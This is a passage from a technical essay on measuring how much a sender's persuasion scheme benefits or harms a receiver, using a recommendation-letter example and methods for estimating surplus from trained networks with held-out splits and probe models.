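*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) studies a sender who wants the receiver to adopt something. The sender's regret is how much higher the probability of adoption could have been if the sender had known the receiver's utility. The sender looks for the scheme that minimizes its worst-case regret.

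If the sender knows nothing about the utility and there are two states, the smallest worst-case regret is 1/2. When the good state has a prior of at most 1/2, the sender can achieve this by inducing a posterior of zero half the time and twice the prior the other half. In the letter example, these posteriors are 0 and 2/3, which is Half-way. If the firm hires at either posterior, the professor places at least half the class, so his regret is at most 1/2. If it hires only above 2/3, even a professor who knew the firm's utility would place less than half. A professor with no interest in the firm's welfare could therefore choose Half-way just to limit his own regret.

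This protection disappears as the number of states grows. With $n$ states the regret is at least $1 - 2/\sqrt{n}$, so with 100 states it is at least 0.8. The sender can't tell which states the receiver likes, so it can't pool the right ones together.

Knowing the ranking of the states is enough to prevent this. Babichenko and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is then at most $1/e \approx 0.37$ for any number of states, and exactly $1/e$ if the best state has a prior of at most $1/e$. The letter meets this condition. For each student, the professor draws a share $q$ between $1/e$ and 1 with density $1/q$. He then writes letters as if to cover that share of the class, strong students first, and states $q$ in the letter. The posterior after such a letter is $1/(3q)$, so a firm with threshold $t \ge 1/3$ hires when $q \le 1/(3t)$. The professor's payoff is

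$$\int_{1/e}^{1/(3t)} q \cdot \frac{1}{q}\,dq = \frac{1}{3t} - \frac{1}{e}$$

for thresholds up to $e/3 \approx 0.91$. A professor who knew $t$ would get $1/(3t)$, so the regret is $1/e$ at every one of these thresholds.

If the sender has a probability distribution over the receiver's possible utilities, the standard model applies again, as Babichenko and colleagues note, because the distribution determines how likely each posterior is to produce each action. If the professor believes that thresholds are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, his best scheme is to recommend every strong student and a third of the weak ones. This produces a posterior of 0.6, which meets every firm's threshold. The table shows the outcome for a firm whose threshold is actually 1/2.

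| What the professor knows about the firm | Professor's payoff | Firm's recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| The exact threshold | 0.67 | 0 |
| Thresholds are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Only that it prefers strong students | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(The professor who knows the ranking does worse here than the one who knows nothing because his scheme insures him against much more lenient and much stricter firms. Its worst case over all firms that prefer strong students is better.)

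The firm gains in the last three rows only because the professor is unsure what it will accept. A surplus in such a case isn't evidence that the sender cares about the receiver, because it could disappear once the sender learned the receiver's threshold.

Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, study much smaller uncertainty, where the sender knows each of the receiver's payoffs to within a small margin. They ask whether the sender can still get close to its commitment payoff. Maximizing the sender's worst-case payoff and minimizing its worst-case regret succeed in exactly the same problems, which are those where the sender's best payoff doesn't depend on the receiver breaking ties in the sender's favor. These include almost all persuasion problems.

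In the letter example, if the firm's threshold might be anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51, the professor can aim at 0.51 and still place 65% of the class instead of 67%.

In one of the exceptions, a recruiter can reject a candidate, offer a short contract or offer a long one. The candidate is equally likely to be qualified or not, and wants the long contract. The recruiter is almost indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified candidate. If he breaks ties in the candidate's favor, full disclosure gives her a payoff of 0.5. If he likes the long contract even slightly less than the short one, he never offers it, and her best payoff falls below 0.1.

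The two cautious strategies can give the recruiter very different payoffs in this example, so robustness for the sender doesn't determine how the receiver fares. To maximize her worst payoff, the candidate induces posteriors of 0 and 0.75. At 0.75 the recruiter is indifferent between rejection and a short contract, so he does no better than if she had disclosed nothing. Her worst-case regret under that scheme is at least 0.4. Full disclosure keeps it below 0.1 and gives the recruiter the highest payoff he could get from any scheme.

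Gradwohl and colleagues prove that small errors in the receiver's payoffs can never raise the sender's best payoff by much, even in the exceptional problems where they can lower it sharply. An auditor who knows the receiver's payoffs approximately can therefore solve the sender's linear program and treat the result as an approximate ceiling on what the sender can earn from a rational receiver. If the sender earns clearly more, the receiver isn't responding rationally to the scheme. When the receiver's utility could lie anywhere in a wider range, the auditor should use the highest ceiling in that range. For thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, this is $1/(3 \times 0.4) = 5/6$, so a professor who places more than five sixths of the class must be placing some students against the firm's interests, whatever its exact threshold in that range. Earning less than the ceiling doesn't show that the sender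 respects the receiver's interests, because a rational firm with $t = 0.6$ would hire at most five ninths of the class.

The auditor's measures are less sensitive than the sender's payoff to small errors in the receiver's payoffs. If every payoff of the receiver is correct to within $\eta$, then $W$, $V_0$ and $V_1$ are each correct to within $\eta$, and the surplus and the shortfall to within $2\eta$. These measures do not jump, because the scheme is fixed and nobody is optimizing against the error. Only the recovered fraction can change sharply, and only when full disclosure is worth little.

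### What each measure requires

The table assumes that the auditor knows the scheme and the prior. Realized surplus, the sender's gain and the sender's share also require a record of what the receiver did, and U-calibration requires messages that state probabilities.

| Measure | No knowledge of the receiver's payoffs | Ranking of states only | A range of payoffs | A distribution over receivers | Sender's utility needed? |
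|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realized surplus | Nothing | Only a comparison with acting at random equally often | Interval, possibly of unclear sign | Average | No |
| Potential surplus | At least 0, with an upper bound if payoffs are capped | The same with two states | Interval, starting at 0 if a receiver may not care | Average | No |
| Shortfall from full disclosure | Upper bound if payoffs are capped | The same with two states | Interval, but costly to compute with many states | Average | No |
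| Recovered fraction | Interval, often starting at 0 | The same with two states | Interval | Average, by either of two methods | No |
| Sender's gain | Number, if the auditor knows what the receiver does under silence | Number, on the same condition | Number, on the same condition | Number, on the same condition | Yes |
| Sender's share | Nothing | Nothing | Interval, given a common unit | Average, given a common unit | Yes |
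| Blackwell order | Ranks some pairs of schemes | Can rank more pairs with three or more states | Can rank more pairs | Average surpluses rank every pair | No |
| U-calibration error | Number | Number | Number, with the worst case limited to the range | Average regret instead of the worst | No |
| Mutual information and honesty score | Number, but for one particular receiver | The same | The same | The same | No |

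## Can the receiver's choices reveal what it wants?

An auditor who doesn't know the receiver's payoffs may still have a record of its choices. The obedience inequality takes the payoffs as given and restricts the scheme. The auditor can read it the other way, taking the scheme and the choices as given and the payoffs as unknown. If a receiver that knows the scheme chooses action $a$ after message $m$, then for every alternative $a'$

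$$\sum_s P(s \mid m)\,\bigl[v(s,a) - v(s,a')\bigr] \ge 0$$

The posteriors are now fixed numbers, so each observed choice gives a linear inequality on $v$. The payoffs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex set, which the auditor can use as $K$ in the worst-case calculations. A receiver that is indifferent among all actions satisfies every inequality, so the auditor still has to fix the scale of the payoffs.

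If a threshold receiver hires at a posterior $p$, then $t \le p$, and if it declines, then $t \ge p$. Suppose a firm hires at a posterior of 2/3, when a student has a Half-way letter, and declines at 1/5, when a student has no letter from a Cautious professor. Its threshold is then between 1/5 and 2/3. The table shows what this implies for the recovered fraction and how two more choices would help.

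| Observed choices | Threshold | Half-way | Sender-optimal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires at 2/3, declines at 1/5 | 1/5 to 2/3 | 0 to 3/4 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Also declines at 1/3, with no letters at all | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 3/4 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Also hires at 1/2 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |

The intervals in the first row are the same as for an unknown receiver, so the first two choices didn't narrow them. A firm that follows Half-way letters might be only just willing to, in which case the letters are worth nothing to it. Under any scheme with two messages, a two-action receiver that follows the recommendations could have a threshold equal to the posterior at which it acts, so its obedience can't prove that it gains. The auditor needs to see a choice at some other posterior, such as the firm's decision to hire at even odds in the last row.

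### Records without the messages

Sometimes the auditor knows only whom the firm hired and which students were strong. The share of strong students among those hired is the average of the posteriors at which the firm hired. Expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, so if hiring was best at each of those posteriors, it was also best at their average. The inequality therefore still holds when the auditor replaces $P(s \mid m)$ with $P(a,s)$, the joint frequency of action $a$ and state $s$.

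In *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, Caplin and Martin (2015) show that a Bayesian receiver could have made a given set of choices exactly when it could not have raised its utility by replacing one action with another every time it took the first. An auditor who doesn't know the receiver's utility function can use a linear program to look for one under which the choices pass this test.

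*Revealed Bayesian Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) gives an example with two equally likely states. A person who guesses the state correctly wins a good prize, worth 1, and otherwise gets a bad one, worth 0. The person is right 80% of the time. In a second problem, the person can take a medium prize instead of guessing. They now guess state 1 a quarter of the time and are always right when they do. They guess state 2 another quarter of the time and are right in 80% of those cases. They take the medium prize the other half of the time, and state 2 holds in 60% of those cases.

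The medium prize must be worth at least 0.6, because the person took it when guessing state 2 would have succeeded 60% of the time. It can't be worth more than 0.8, because the person sometimes preferred a guess with an 80% chance of success. Assumptions about how the person learns can narrow this range:

| Assumption about learning | Value of the medium prize |
|---|---|
| Learning may be costly | 0.6 to 0.8 |
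| The person can choose from the same sources in both problems, at no cost | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| The person has the same information in both problems | 0.8 |

In the middle row, the person could have used the first problem's information in the second and earned 0.8. They actually earned 0.45 plus half the value of the medium prize, so the prize must be worth at least 0.7. In the last row, the person must have sometimes guessed state 2 and sometimes taken the medium prize at the same 80% belief, which makes sense only if the two options were equally good. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) describes a further test for costly learning in general, which requires that rotating choice probabilities between decision problems can't improve utility.

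An auditor can use the last row if the scheme is fixed and the receiver reads every message. A receiver with limited attention may read more carefully when more is at stake, so the auditor would have to allow the wider ranges for such a receiver.

Sometimes the auditor knows the payoffs but not the messages. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022) show in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information* how to predict what a decision-maker would do in a new problem with the same information. They imagine the decision-maker facing both problems at once and look for every joint pattern of choices that satisfies obedience and matches the record. These conditions are linear, so a linear program can find the range of possible payoffs.

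Suppose a firm with a threshold of 1/2 hires half the class, including every strong student, and the auditor wants to know what the same letters would be worth to a firm with a threshold of 3/4. The hired students' letters may all have given a posterior of 2/3, in which case the stricter firm would hire no one. Or a third of those letters may have guaranteed a strong student while the rest gave even odds. The stricter firm would then hire a sixth of the class and gain 1/24 per student in the class, half of what full disclosure would give it. So the recovered fraction for the stricter firm is between 0 and 1/2.

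Caplin and Martin (2021), in *Comparison of Decisions under Unknown Experiments*, give a condition that holds exactly when every information source consistent with one set of decisions is more valuable than every source consistent with another. An auditor could use it to rank two senders without seeing their messages. If the condition fails in both directions, the auditor can't rank the senders from the decisions alone.

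### What the sender's scheme shows about the receiver

A sender-optimal scheme for the letter puts the posterior exactly at the firm's threshold, so a well-trained professor's scheme is evidence of that threshold. If he recommends every strong student and a fraction $y$ of the weak ones, the posterior after a letter is $1/(1+2y)$. An auditor who finds $y = 1/2$ would infer a threshold of 1/2.

The firm's choices already give half of this inference, because a firm that hires at 1/2 can't have a higher threshold. The other half comes from assuming that the professor is good at getting students hired. If the threshold were much lower, he could have recommended more weak students. A professor whose letters give a posterior of $p$ places $1/(3p)$ of the class, and the most he could place is $1/(3t)$ when $t$ is at least 1/3. If training got him within $\delta$ of that maximum, then

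$$\frac{1}{t} \le \frac{1}{p} + 3\delta$$

With $p = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is between about 0.465 and 0.5.

This assumes that the professor wants every student hired, that he trained against this firm or one like it, and that the firm understands his letters. It also assumes that nothing else in training made him more informative. A penalty for violating obedience, uncertainty about the firm's threshold, or a firm that learns from past letters could each lead him to make his recommendations more reliable than the firm requires, and the auditor would then overestimate the threshold.

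The auditor also can't use this inference to judge the professor it came from. Inferring the threshold from Half-way's letters gives 2/3, and at that threshold the letters are worth nothing. The recovered fraction would be 0 for any such scheme, including one that leaves the firm with a real gain. The inference is more useful for judging a different sender that serves the same receiver.

With more states, a single scheme reveals less about what the receiver wants. Suppose weak, fair and strong students are equally common, and a sender-optimal professor recommends all the fair and strong students and half of the weak ones. The firm's gains from hiring them then satisfy $d_3 + d_2 + d_1/2 = 0$, where $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the gains from weak, fair and strong students. Both $(-4, 1, 1)$ and $(-4, -1, 3)$ satisfy this equation. If a professor wrote letters only for fair students, a firm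 with the first set of gains would get a surplus of 1/3 per student, while a firm with the second set would get nothing.

### Learning a receiver's cutoff by probing

A sender can also learn about the receiver deliberately, by trying different schemes and watching how the receiver responds. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* studies a sender who knows the receiver's payoffs but not $\alpha$, which measures how strongly the receiver updates. With two states and two actions, the sender only needs to find the cutoff, the lowest correct posterior at which the receiver acts. The same kind of search would work if the unknown were the receiver's threshold.

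Suppose the firm's cutoff is 1/2 and the professor doesn't know it. If he aims for a posterior of 0.55, the firm hires everyone with a letter, and he places 0.61 of the class instead of the 0.67 he could have placed by aiming for exactly 1/2. If he aims for 0.49, he places nobody. One attempt at 0.49 therefore loses him as many placements as eleven attempts at 0.55.

A binary search does not account for this difference. It repeatedly tests the midpoint of the range of possible values for $\alpha$, so many of its probes can be too aggressive, and its regret grows with $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. Regret is the total payoff the sender loses compared with a sender who knows $\alpha$ from the start.

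Pan and co-authors propose a search that starts at the cautious end and moves forward in small steps. When the receiver refuses to act, the search returns to the last step that worked and squares the step size, from 1/2 to 1/4, then 1/16 and so on. The sender makes at most one aggressive probe at each step size, and narrowing the range to 1/10,000 takes five step sizes, while a binary search would need 14 informative tests. When the range has width $L$, the next step size is about $L^2$, so crossing the range takes about $1/L$ cautious probes, each adding at most about $L$ to the regret. Each stage therefore adds a roughly constant amount of regret, and the total grows only with $\log\log T$. Pan and co-authors prove that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly. They also extend the method to any finite number of states and actions by adding an initial stage that narrows the range of $\alpha$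 before the cautious search begins.

In the letter example, the firm gains what the professor loses by probing cautiously. At a posterior of 0.55, the firm gains 0.06 per student. This gain shrinks as the professor approaches the cutoff, so an auditor who measured it only early in the search would overestimate what the firm gains later.

An auditor with the professor's log could place the cutoff between the highest posterior at which the firm refused and the lowest at which it hired. An auditor running a separate test could use a binary search, since it has no reason to protect the professor's payoff. If the cutoff is known to lie between 1/5 and 2/3, seven informative choices would narrow that range to a width of less than 0.004. This assumes that the receiver always makes the same choice at the same posterior. Pan and co-authors leave noisy choices as an open problem.

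Choices can also look noisy because the receiver knows something the auditor doesn't. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, study a receiver who chooses between two actions and also gets messages from another source, such as customer reviews. The sender knows the payoffs and the prior, and observes the states and the receiver's actions, but never sees the other source.

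Suppose our firm, with a threshold of 1/2, also checks references. Strong students get a good reference 60% of the time and weak students 20% of the time. A good reference triples the odds that a student is strong, so the firm hires if the letter alone gives a posterior of at least 1/4. A bad reference halves the odds, so the firm then needs a letter that gives at least 2/3. As the professor raises the posterior his letters give, the share of recommended students the firm hires changes in two jumps:

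| Posterior from the letter alone | Strong students hired | Weak students hired |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | 0% | 0% |
| 1/4 to 2/3 | 60% | 20% |
| Above 2/3 | 100% | 100% |

The sizes of the jumps show how often each kind of student gets each reference. Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm looks for such jumps along a line through the possible beliefs, so it doesn't have to explore every region separately. Its regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

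In this two-state example, an auditor could also use the jumps to recover an unknown threshold. At the first jump, the letter gives odds of 1 to 3, and the good reference triples them to even odds. At the second, the letter gives odds of 2 to 1, and the bad reference halves them to even odds. Both jumps therefore indicate a threshold probability of 1/2. If they had indicated different thresholds, the auditor would know that the firm wasn't combining the evidence by Bayes' rule.

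The references also change how much the letters are worth to the firm. Without letters, the firm can hire students with good references and earn 1/15 per student. With Sender-optimal letters, it hires students who have both a letter and a good reference and earns 2/15. The letters therefore add 1/15 per student, whereas they would add nothing for an uninformed firm.

### Unusual tastes or faulty updating?

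A cutoff alone doesn't show whether a receiver has strict standards or discounts what it hears. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, argues more generally that ordinary choice data don't separate utilities from perception. Suppose one firm updates correctly and has a threshold of 2/3, while another has a threshold of 1/2 but moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. At a prior of 1/3, both hire only when the correct posterior is at least 2/3. Letters that move the correct posterior to either 2/3 or 0 are worth nothing to the first firm, but they give the second firm half the gain it would get from full disclosure.

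Changing the prior can distinguish the two firms. If 40% of students are strong, the first firm's cutoff stays at 2/3 and the second's falls to 0.6. This test works only if the second firm discounts evidence by the same factor at both priors.

The problem is worse when the sender has misled the receiver. Suppose a professor recommends everybody and a firm that still trusts him hires them all. An auditor who assumes the firm understands the letters sees it hire at a posterior of 1/3 and infers a threshold of at most 1/3. A firm with that threshold would have hired everybody without letters, so the auditor finds no harm, although the actual firm loses 1/3 per student. If the professor recommends only the weak students and the firm hires them, the auditor could conclude that the firm prefers weak students and that the letters serve it perfectly.

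An auditor who infers payoffs by assuming that no switch of actions would help the receiver has in effect assumed that the receiver responds perfectly. Such a receiver never earns less than the no-information benchmark, so the realized surplus can't be negative under the inferred payoffs, whatever choices were recorded. Yet Morris and Shin, in *The rationality and efficacy of decisions under uncertainty*, show that information can have negative value when the receiver doesn't know how messages relate to states.

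To detect harm, the auditor needs evidence from outside the record. An auditor who knew that the firm prefers strong students could detect a professor who recommends only weak ones. Earlier choices can help too. If the firm used to decline students when it had no letters, its threshold is above 1/3, which contradicts its later choice to hire everybody at the same posterior. Either its tastes have changed or it is misreading the letters. The best evidence would come from choices made before the sender could influence the receiver's beliefs, or from tests in which the auditor tells the receiver the true odds.

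### What unlimited data would leave open

Some payoffs can't be told apart, even with perfect records of choices. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain indistinguishable with unlimited data, for agents that make a sequence of decisions. They judge a data source by what it will be used for, so ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question at hand.

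By this standard, a complete record of a two-action Bayesian receiver's choices is enough to determine the recovered fraction. The record shows the beliefs at which the receiver switches actions. These determine its gains from acting up to a common scale factor, which doesn't affect the fraction. The surplus and the sender's share do depend on that factor, so no record of such choices can determine them.

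A receiver that makes mistakes can reveal more about what it wants than one that doesn't. Skalse and colleagues consider agents that choose better actions more often, at a rate that depends on how much better they are. Suppose a firm gains 1 from a good hire and loses 1 from a bad one, and hires 80% of the time at a posterior of 2/3, where hiring is worth 1/3 on average. In this model, it would hire about 70% of the time at a posterior of 0.6, where hiring is worth 0.2. An auditor who knows how sensitive the firm is to payoffs can infer the size of its stakes from these rates, but if the auditor is wrong about the sensitivity, the inferred stakes will be wrong too. Skalse and colleagues warn that people's choices rarely follow such a model exactly.

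Their analysis also shows why payoffs inferred in one setting may not apply in another. Suppose half of all strong students leave the firm within a year, and the auditor infers that hiring one is worth 1 on average. A strong student could be worth 2 if they stay and 0 if they leave, or the reverse. If a new contract makes 90% of them stay, hiring one is worth 1.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on outcomes in this way, the inferred reward can imply any expected value for an action whose consequences have changed.

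### Artificial and human receivers

Developers of an artificial receiver can often avoid these problems by reading its reward function from the training code. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, for example, the firm's payoffs are part of the setup. An auditor can use them to calculate the surplus and use the receiver's choices to check how well it has learned. If the reward implies a threshold of 1/2 but the network hires only at 0.6 or above, the network is making a mistake, and the auditor shouldn't treat 0.6 as its preference.

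The reward function may still be the wrong standard if the artificial receiver acts for somebody else. A purchasing agent trained to minimize price could earn a high reward from messages that lead its owner to buy poor goods. The auditor needs the owner's payoffs to find out whether the owner gained.

The auditor can't directly observe a human receiver's reward function, so they have to infer it from the person's choices and from what else is known about the person's interests. Repeating tests with stated odds at different priors can narrow the range of possible thresholds and reveal some errors in updating. The auditor can also measure the stakes in money by asking how much the person would pay for the messages, although someone who misunderstands the messages will also misjudge what they are worth.

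## How are these quantities estimated from a trained network?

When a sender has few states and few messages, the auditor needs little statistical estimation. For example, a network that sends 0 or 1 computes a probability for each, so the auditor can feed it every state, read off $\varphi(m \mid s)$ and apply the formulas. Most trained senders have too many possible states or messages for this, so the auditor has to work from a sample.

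### The procedure

1. Freeze the sender: its weights, any history it remembers, and the way it picks a message from its probabilities.
2. Draw states from the distribution the sender meets in use. For each episode, record the state, the message and the actual receiver's action.
3. Split the episodes into two halves at random. In the first half, find the action with the highest total payoff after each message:

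$$\hat a(m) = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,m_i = m} v(s_i, a)$$

4. Score this rule on the second half by averaging $v(s_i, \hat a(m_i))$. Then swap the halves and average the two scores.
5. Run a silent arm. Shuffle the messages across episodes, so that they no longer have anything to do with the states, and repeat steps 3 and 4.
6. Run an open arm. Replace each message with the state itself and repeat steps 3 and 4.

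With enough data, the silent arm gives the no-information benchmark $V_0$ and the open arm gives the full-disclosure benchmark $V_1$. The potential surplus is the score in step 4 minus $V_0$, and the realized surplus is the actual receiver's average payoff minus $V_0$.

The first two steps are easy to get wrong. Suppose a trained professor recommends weak students with probability 0.49. If the developer deploys him to always send the likelier message, he recommends no weak students and becomes Open. If the probability were 0.51, he would recommend every student. An auditor who samples messages when the deployed system doesn't, or the reverse, is therefore measuring a different scheme from the deployed one.

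The estimate depends just as much on the mix of states in the test set. Many test sets contain equal numbers of each class. With equal numbers of strong and weak students, the firm would earn 0 without letters, 1/4 with Sender-optimal letters and 1/2 under full disclosure. The recovered fraction would then be 1/2, although it is 0 with the real mix of one strong student in three. If strong students are rare, the auditor can still sample equal numbers and weight each episode by how often its state really occurs.

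### Retraining the receiver in each arm

Steps 5 and 6 fit a new rule each time, which means retraining the receiver in every arm if it is a neural network. Giving the existing receiver shuffled messages and measuring how far its payoff falls takes less effort, but it isn't a good substitute for retraining. The table shows what happens with a firm that hires everyone with a letter.

| Professor's scheme | Payoff with real letters | Payoff with shuffled letters | Apparent gain | Actual gain over silence |
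|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1/3 | −1/9 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Half-way | 1/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Sender-optimal | 0 | −2/9 | 2/9 | 0 |
| Recommends everyone | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |

The firm keeps trusting letters that have become random, so it does worse than a firm that gets no letters. The apparent gain measures how much the firm depends on the letters, meaning what it would lose if they suddenly stopped matching the students. This makes the worthless Sender-optimal letters look valuable and hides the harm done by the professor who recommends everyone.

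If the receiver hasn't been retrained, its payoff in the open arm also understates $V_1$, because a network that has learned to read a 0 or a 1 can't interpret a description of the student. The recovered fraction then comes out too high.

The actual receiver, in the arm with real messages, is the only one the auditor must leave unchanged, because its mistakes are part of the realized surplus. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies the same logic to prediction, training one model with the input and another with an empty input to measure how much the input helps.

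### Why random messages can look valuable

The split in step 3 prevents a large error. Suppose the messages are pure noise, and each one appears three times in the first half. Sometimes two or three of the students who share a message are strong by chance, and the fitted rule then hires after that message. Scored on the same students, the rule gains 1 when two are strong (probability 6/27) and 3 when all three are (probability 1/27). Its average gain is 1/3 per message, or 1/9 per student, which is a third of what full disclosure is worth. On new students, the same rule hires after 7/27 of the messages and loses an average of 1/3 per student hired.

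| Appearances of each message in each half | Scored on the same half | Share of full-disclosure gain | Scored on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 100% | −0.111 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 33% | −0.086 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 6% | −0.026 |
| 30 | 0.002 | 0.6% | −0.006 |

The true value is 0 in every row, and the two estimates lie on either side of it. In general, the estimates bracket the true value on average over samples. The fitted rule is the best one for the half it was fitted to, so on that half it scores at least as well as the truly best rule. On the other half, it can't beat the truly best rule in expectation. An auditor can report both scores as a rough bracket around what a perfect receiver would earn.

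The last column also shows that the shuffled arm can fall below $V_0$ when messages are rare. It is safer to compute $V_0$ directly, by finding the best single action for all the recorded states, and to keep the shuffled arm as a check. If the shuffled arm is well below $V_0$, there is too little data per message, and if it is clearly above, information about the states is leaking through the shuffle or across the split.

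Estimates of mutual information have the same upward bias. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains that in recordings of neurons with few trials, chance differences between the responses to two stimuli make the stimuli seem easier to tell apart than they are. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (Rice, 2026) derives the exact size of this bias for jointly normal variables. The bias doesn't depend on how strongly the variables are related, and adding uninformative variables always increases it. In Rice's model of an investor, the value of a signal is its mutual information divided by the investor's risk aversion, so a data vendor could inflate the measured value of a product by adding noise to it as extra variables.

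Rice checked the formula on stock returns by shifting one group of industries in time, so that its returns no longer lined up with the other group's. The formula predicted a spurious 0.0660 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the shifted data averaged 0.0653 nats.

One remedy is to measure the excess on shuffled data and subtract it. *WolfSociety* (2026), a study of simulated financial agents, does this for mutual information with 16 shuffles. I would not use this method for payoffs, because there the excess depends on how informative the messages are. If every message fully reveals the state, the fitted rule makes no mistakes and its score has no upward bias. Subtracting the 1/9 measured on shuffled data would lower the score from 1/3 to 2/9, so a professor who reveals everything would appear to withhold a third of the value.

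### How many episodes?

After fitting a rule on one half of the data, the auditor scores it by averaging payoffs over the other half. The firm's payoff under Half-way has a standard deviation of about 0.69 per student, so estimating its mean to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 4,500 held-out students. Using Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the auditor would need about 18,400.

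These figures cover the scoring but not the fitting. The fitting error depends on how many rules the auditor could have ended up with. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a bound that covers both, for a receiver that is paid by the logarithmic score. If every log-probability the model can report lies between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ the estimate from $N$ samples is off by at most

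$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of models can fit random noise. It typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a model that never assigns a probability below 1%, $B$ is about 4.6. Reducing the second term alone to 0.1 nats at $\delta = 0.05$ then takes about 51,000 samples, although the total uncertainty about a student is only 0.64 nats. Bounds like this show how the error shrinks with $N$, but they are too loose for choosing a sample size.

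Episodes that share a training run or a conversation aren't independent, and treating them as independent makes the estimated error too small. *WolfSociety* therefore resamples whole experimental runs instead of single decisions.

Sender-optimal letters leave the firm indifferent between hiring and not hiring, so the fitted rule depends on which kind of student happened to be more common in the first half of the data. The firm's estimated surplus stays near 0 either way, but the professor's payoff with the fitted receiver jumps between 2/3 and 0 from one split to the next, and the sender's share jumps with it. A larger sample doesn't fix this, so the auditor should take the sender's gain from the actual receiver's record.

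### Probe receivers

If a message is a long vector or a paragraph, most messages appear only once, and the auditor can't fit a separate action to each. The alternative is a probe receiver, a model trained on the first half to turn any message into an action. Let $F$ be the set of rules that the probe can learn. The best it could do is

$$\text{surplus}_F = \max_{f \in F}\ \sum_{s,m} P(s)\,\varphi(m \mid s)\,v(s, f(m)) \;-\; V_0$$

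This is a payoff version of a quantity that Xu and colleagues define for the logarithmic score. They require that the model can always ignore its input, which keeps the quantity from being negative. It also can't exceed the potential surplus, since $F$ contains only some of the possible rules.

A trained probe may do worse than the best rule in $F$, so its held-out payoff is only a lower bound on the potential surplus, apart from sampling error. *Price Information Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a particular bidding policy for electricity storage can lose money by using a price forecast, even though the forecast's value under the best policy can't be negative. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) likewise notes that estimators of dependence that rely on a trained helper model can be too low when the helper is poor, while direct counting gives estimates that are too high.

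A weak probe underestimates the surplus a sender gives its receiver. Suppose the professor's letter has two parts, each 0 or 1. He picks the first part at random and makes the second match it if the student is strong and differ if the student is weak. The two parts together reveal whether the student is strong, but neither part alone gives any information. Logistic regression, which adds up separate evidence from each part, gives every student a one-in-three chance of being strong. An employer using that probe hires nobody, so the estimated surplus is 0, when the true surplus is 1/3.

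A strong probe has the opposite fault, because it can find information that the receiver would miss. Suppose another professor sends every student the same glowing letter, but leaves two spaces after the first full stop when the student is strong. A large network trained on thousands of letters will find the spaces and earn 1/3, but no employer would. Xu and colleagues give the extreme case of encrypted messages, which contain the opponent's plans in full when measured by mutual information, but are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

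The choice of probe implies a claim about who the receivers are. The most defensible probe has about the same abilities as the actual receiver and trains on about as many messages as that receiver will see. I would also report results from a stronger probe. If the stronger probe gets a much higher payoff, the sender is providing information in a form its receivers can't use. It is up to the auditor to argue whether that counts as disclosure.

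Probe scores also don't always follow the Blackwell order. Decrypting a message adds no information about the state, yet it can raise a probe's score from zero to the maximum. A drop in the score between two checkpoints therefore doesn't show that the sender has become less informative, because its messages may only have become harder for the probe to decode.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, but *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) identifies a setting where its absence can be proved. Vision-language models usually shrink an image before reading it. The paper constructs pairs of images that have different correct answers but become identical, bit for bit, after shrinking, so no model reading the shrunken images can do better than chance on a pair.

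An auditor with access to a sender's probabilities can calculate a limit on how well any receiver could distinguish two states from the messages. If both states produce the same distribution of messages, no receiver can tell them apart. If the distributions differ by a total variation distance of $d$ and the states are equally likely, no receiver can identify the state correctly more than $(1+d)/2$ of the time. For Sender-optimal letters, $d$ is 1/2, so no probe can be right more than 75% of the time on equal numbers of the two types of student.

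### Free-text messages

When every letter is worded differently, direct counting treats each one as a unique message, so the letters appear to reveal the state perfectly. *Explanations are a Means to an End* avoids this by clustering the texts on a training split, finding the best action for each cluster, and scoring those actions on held-out texts. It picks the clustering with the highest held-out payoff among those with a small gap between training and held-out scores. Replacing a text with its cluster is a garbling, so the result is again a lower bound.

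However, clustering can group messages that mean different things, such as "I recommend her without reservation" and "I can't recommend her without reservation", because they share almost every word. Another approach is to train a model to predict the state from the text and then choose the best action for its prediction. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* uses this approach and recommends that the auditor cross-validate the model and check its calibration. A model that predicts 60% when the true probability is 40% would make our firm hire students it should reject.

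For letters with hidden marks like the double space, the auditor could have another model rewrite each letter in plain words before the probe reads it. If the probe's payoff drops sharply, the information was in the letters' wording rather than their content. The rewriting model may also drop real content, so someone should read a sample of the rewritten letters.

### Benchmarks from studies of people using AI advice

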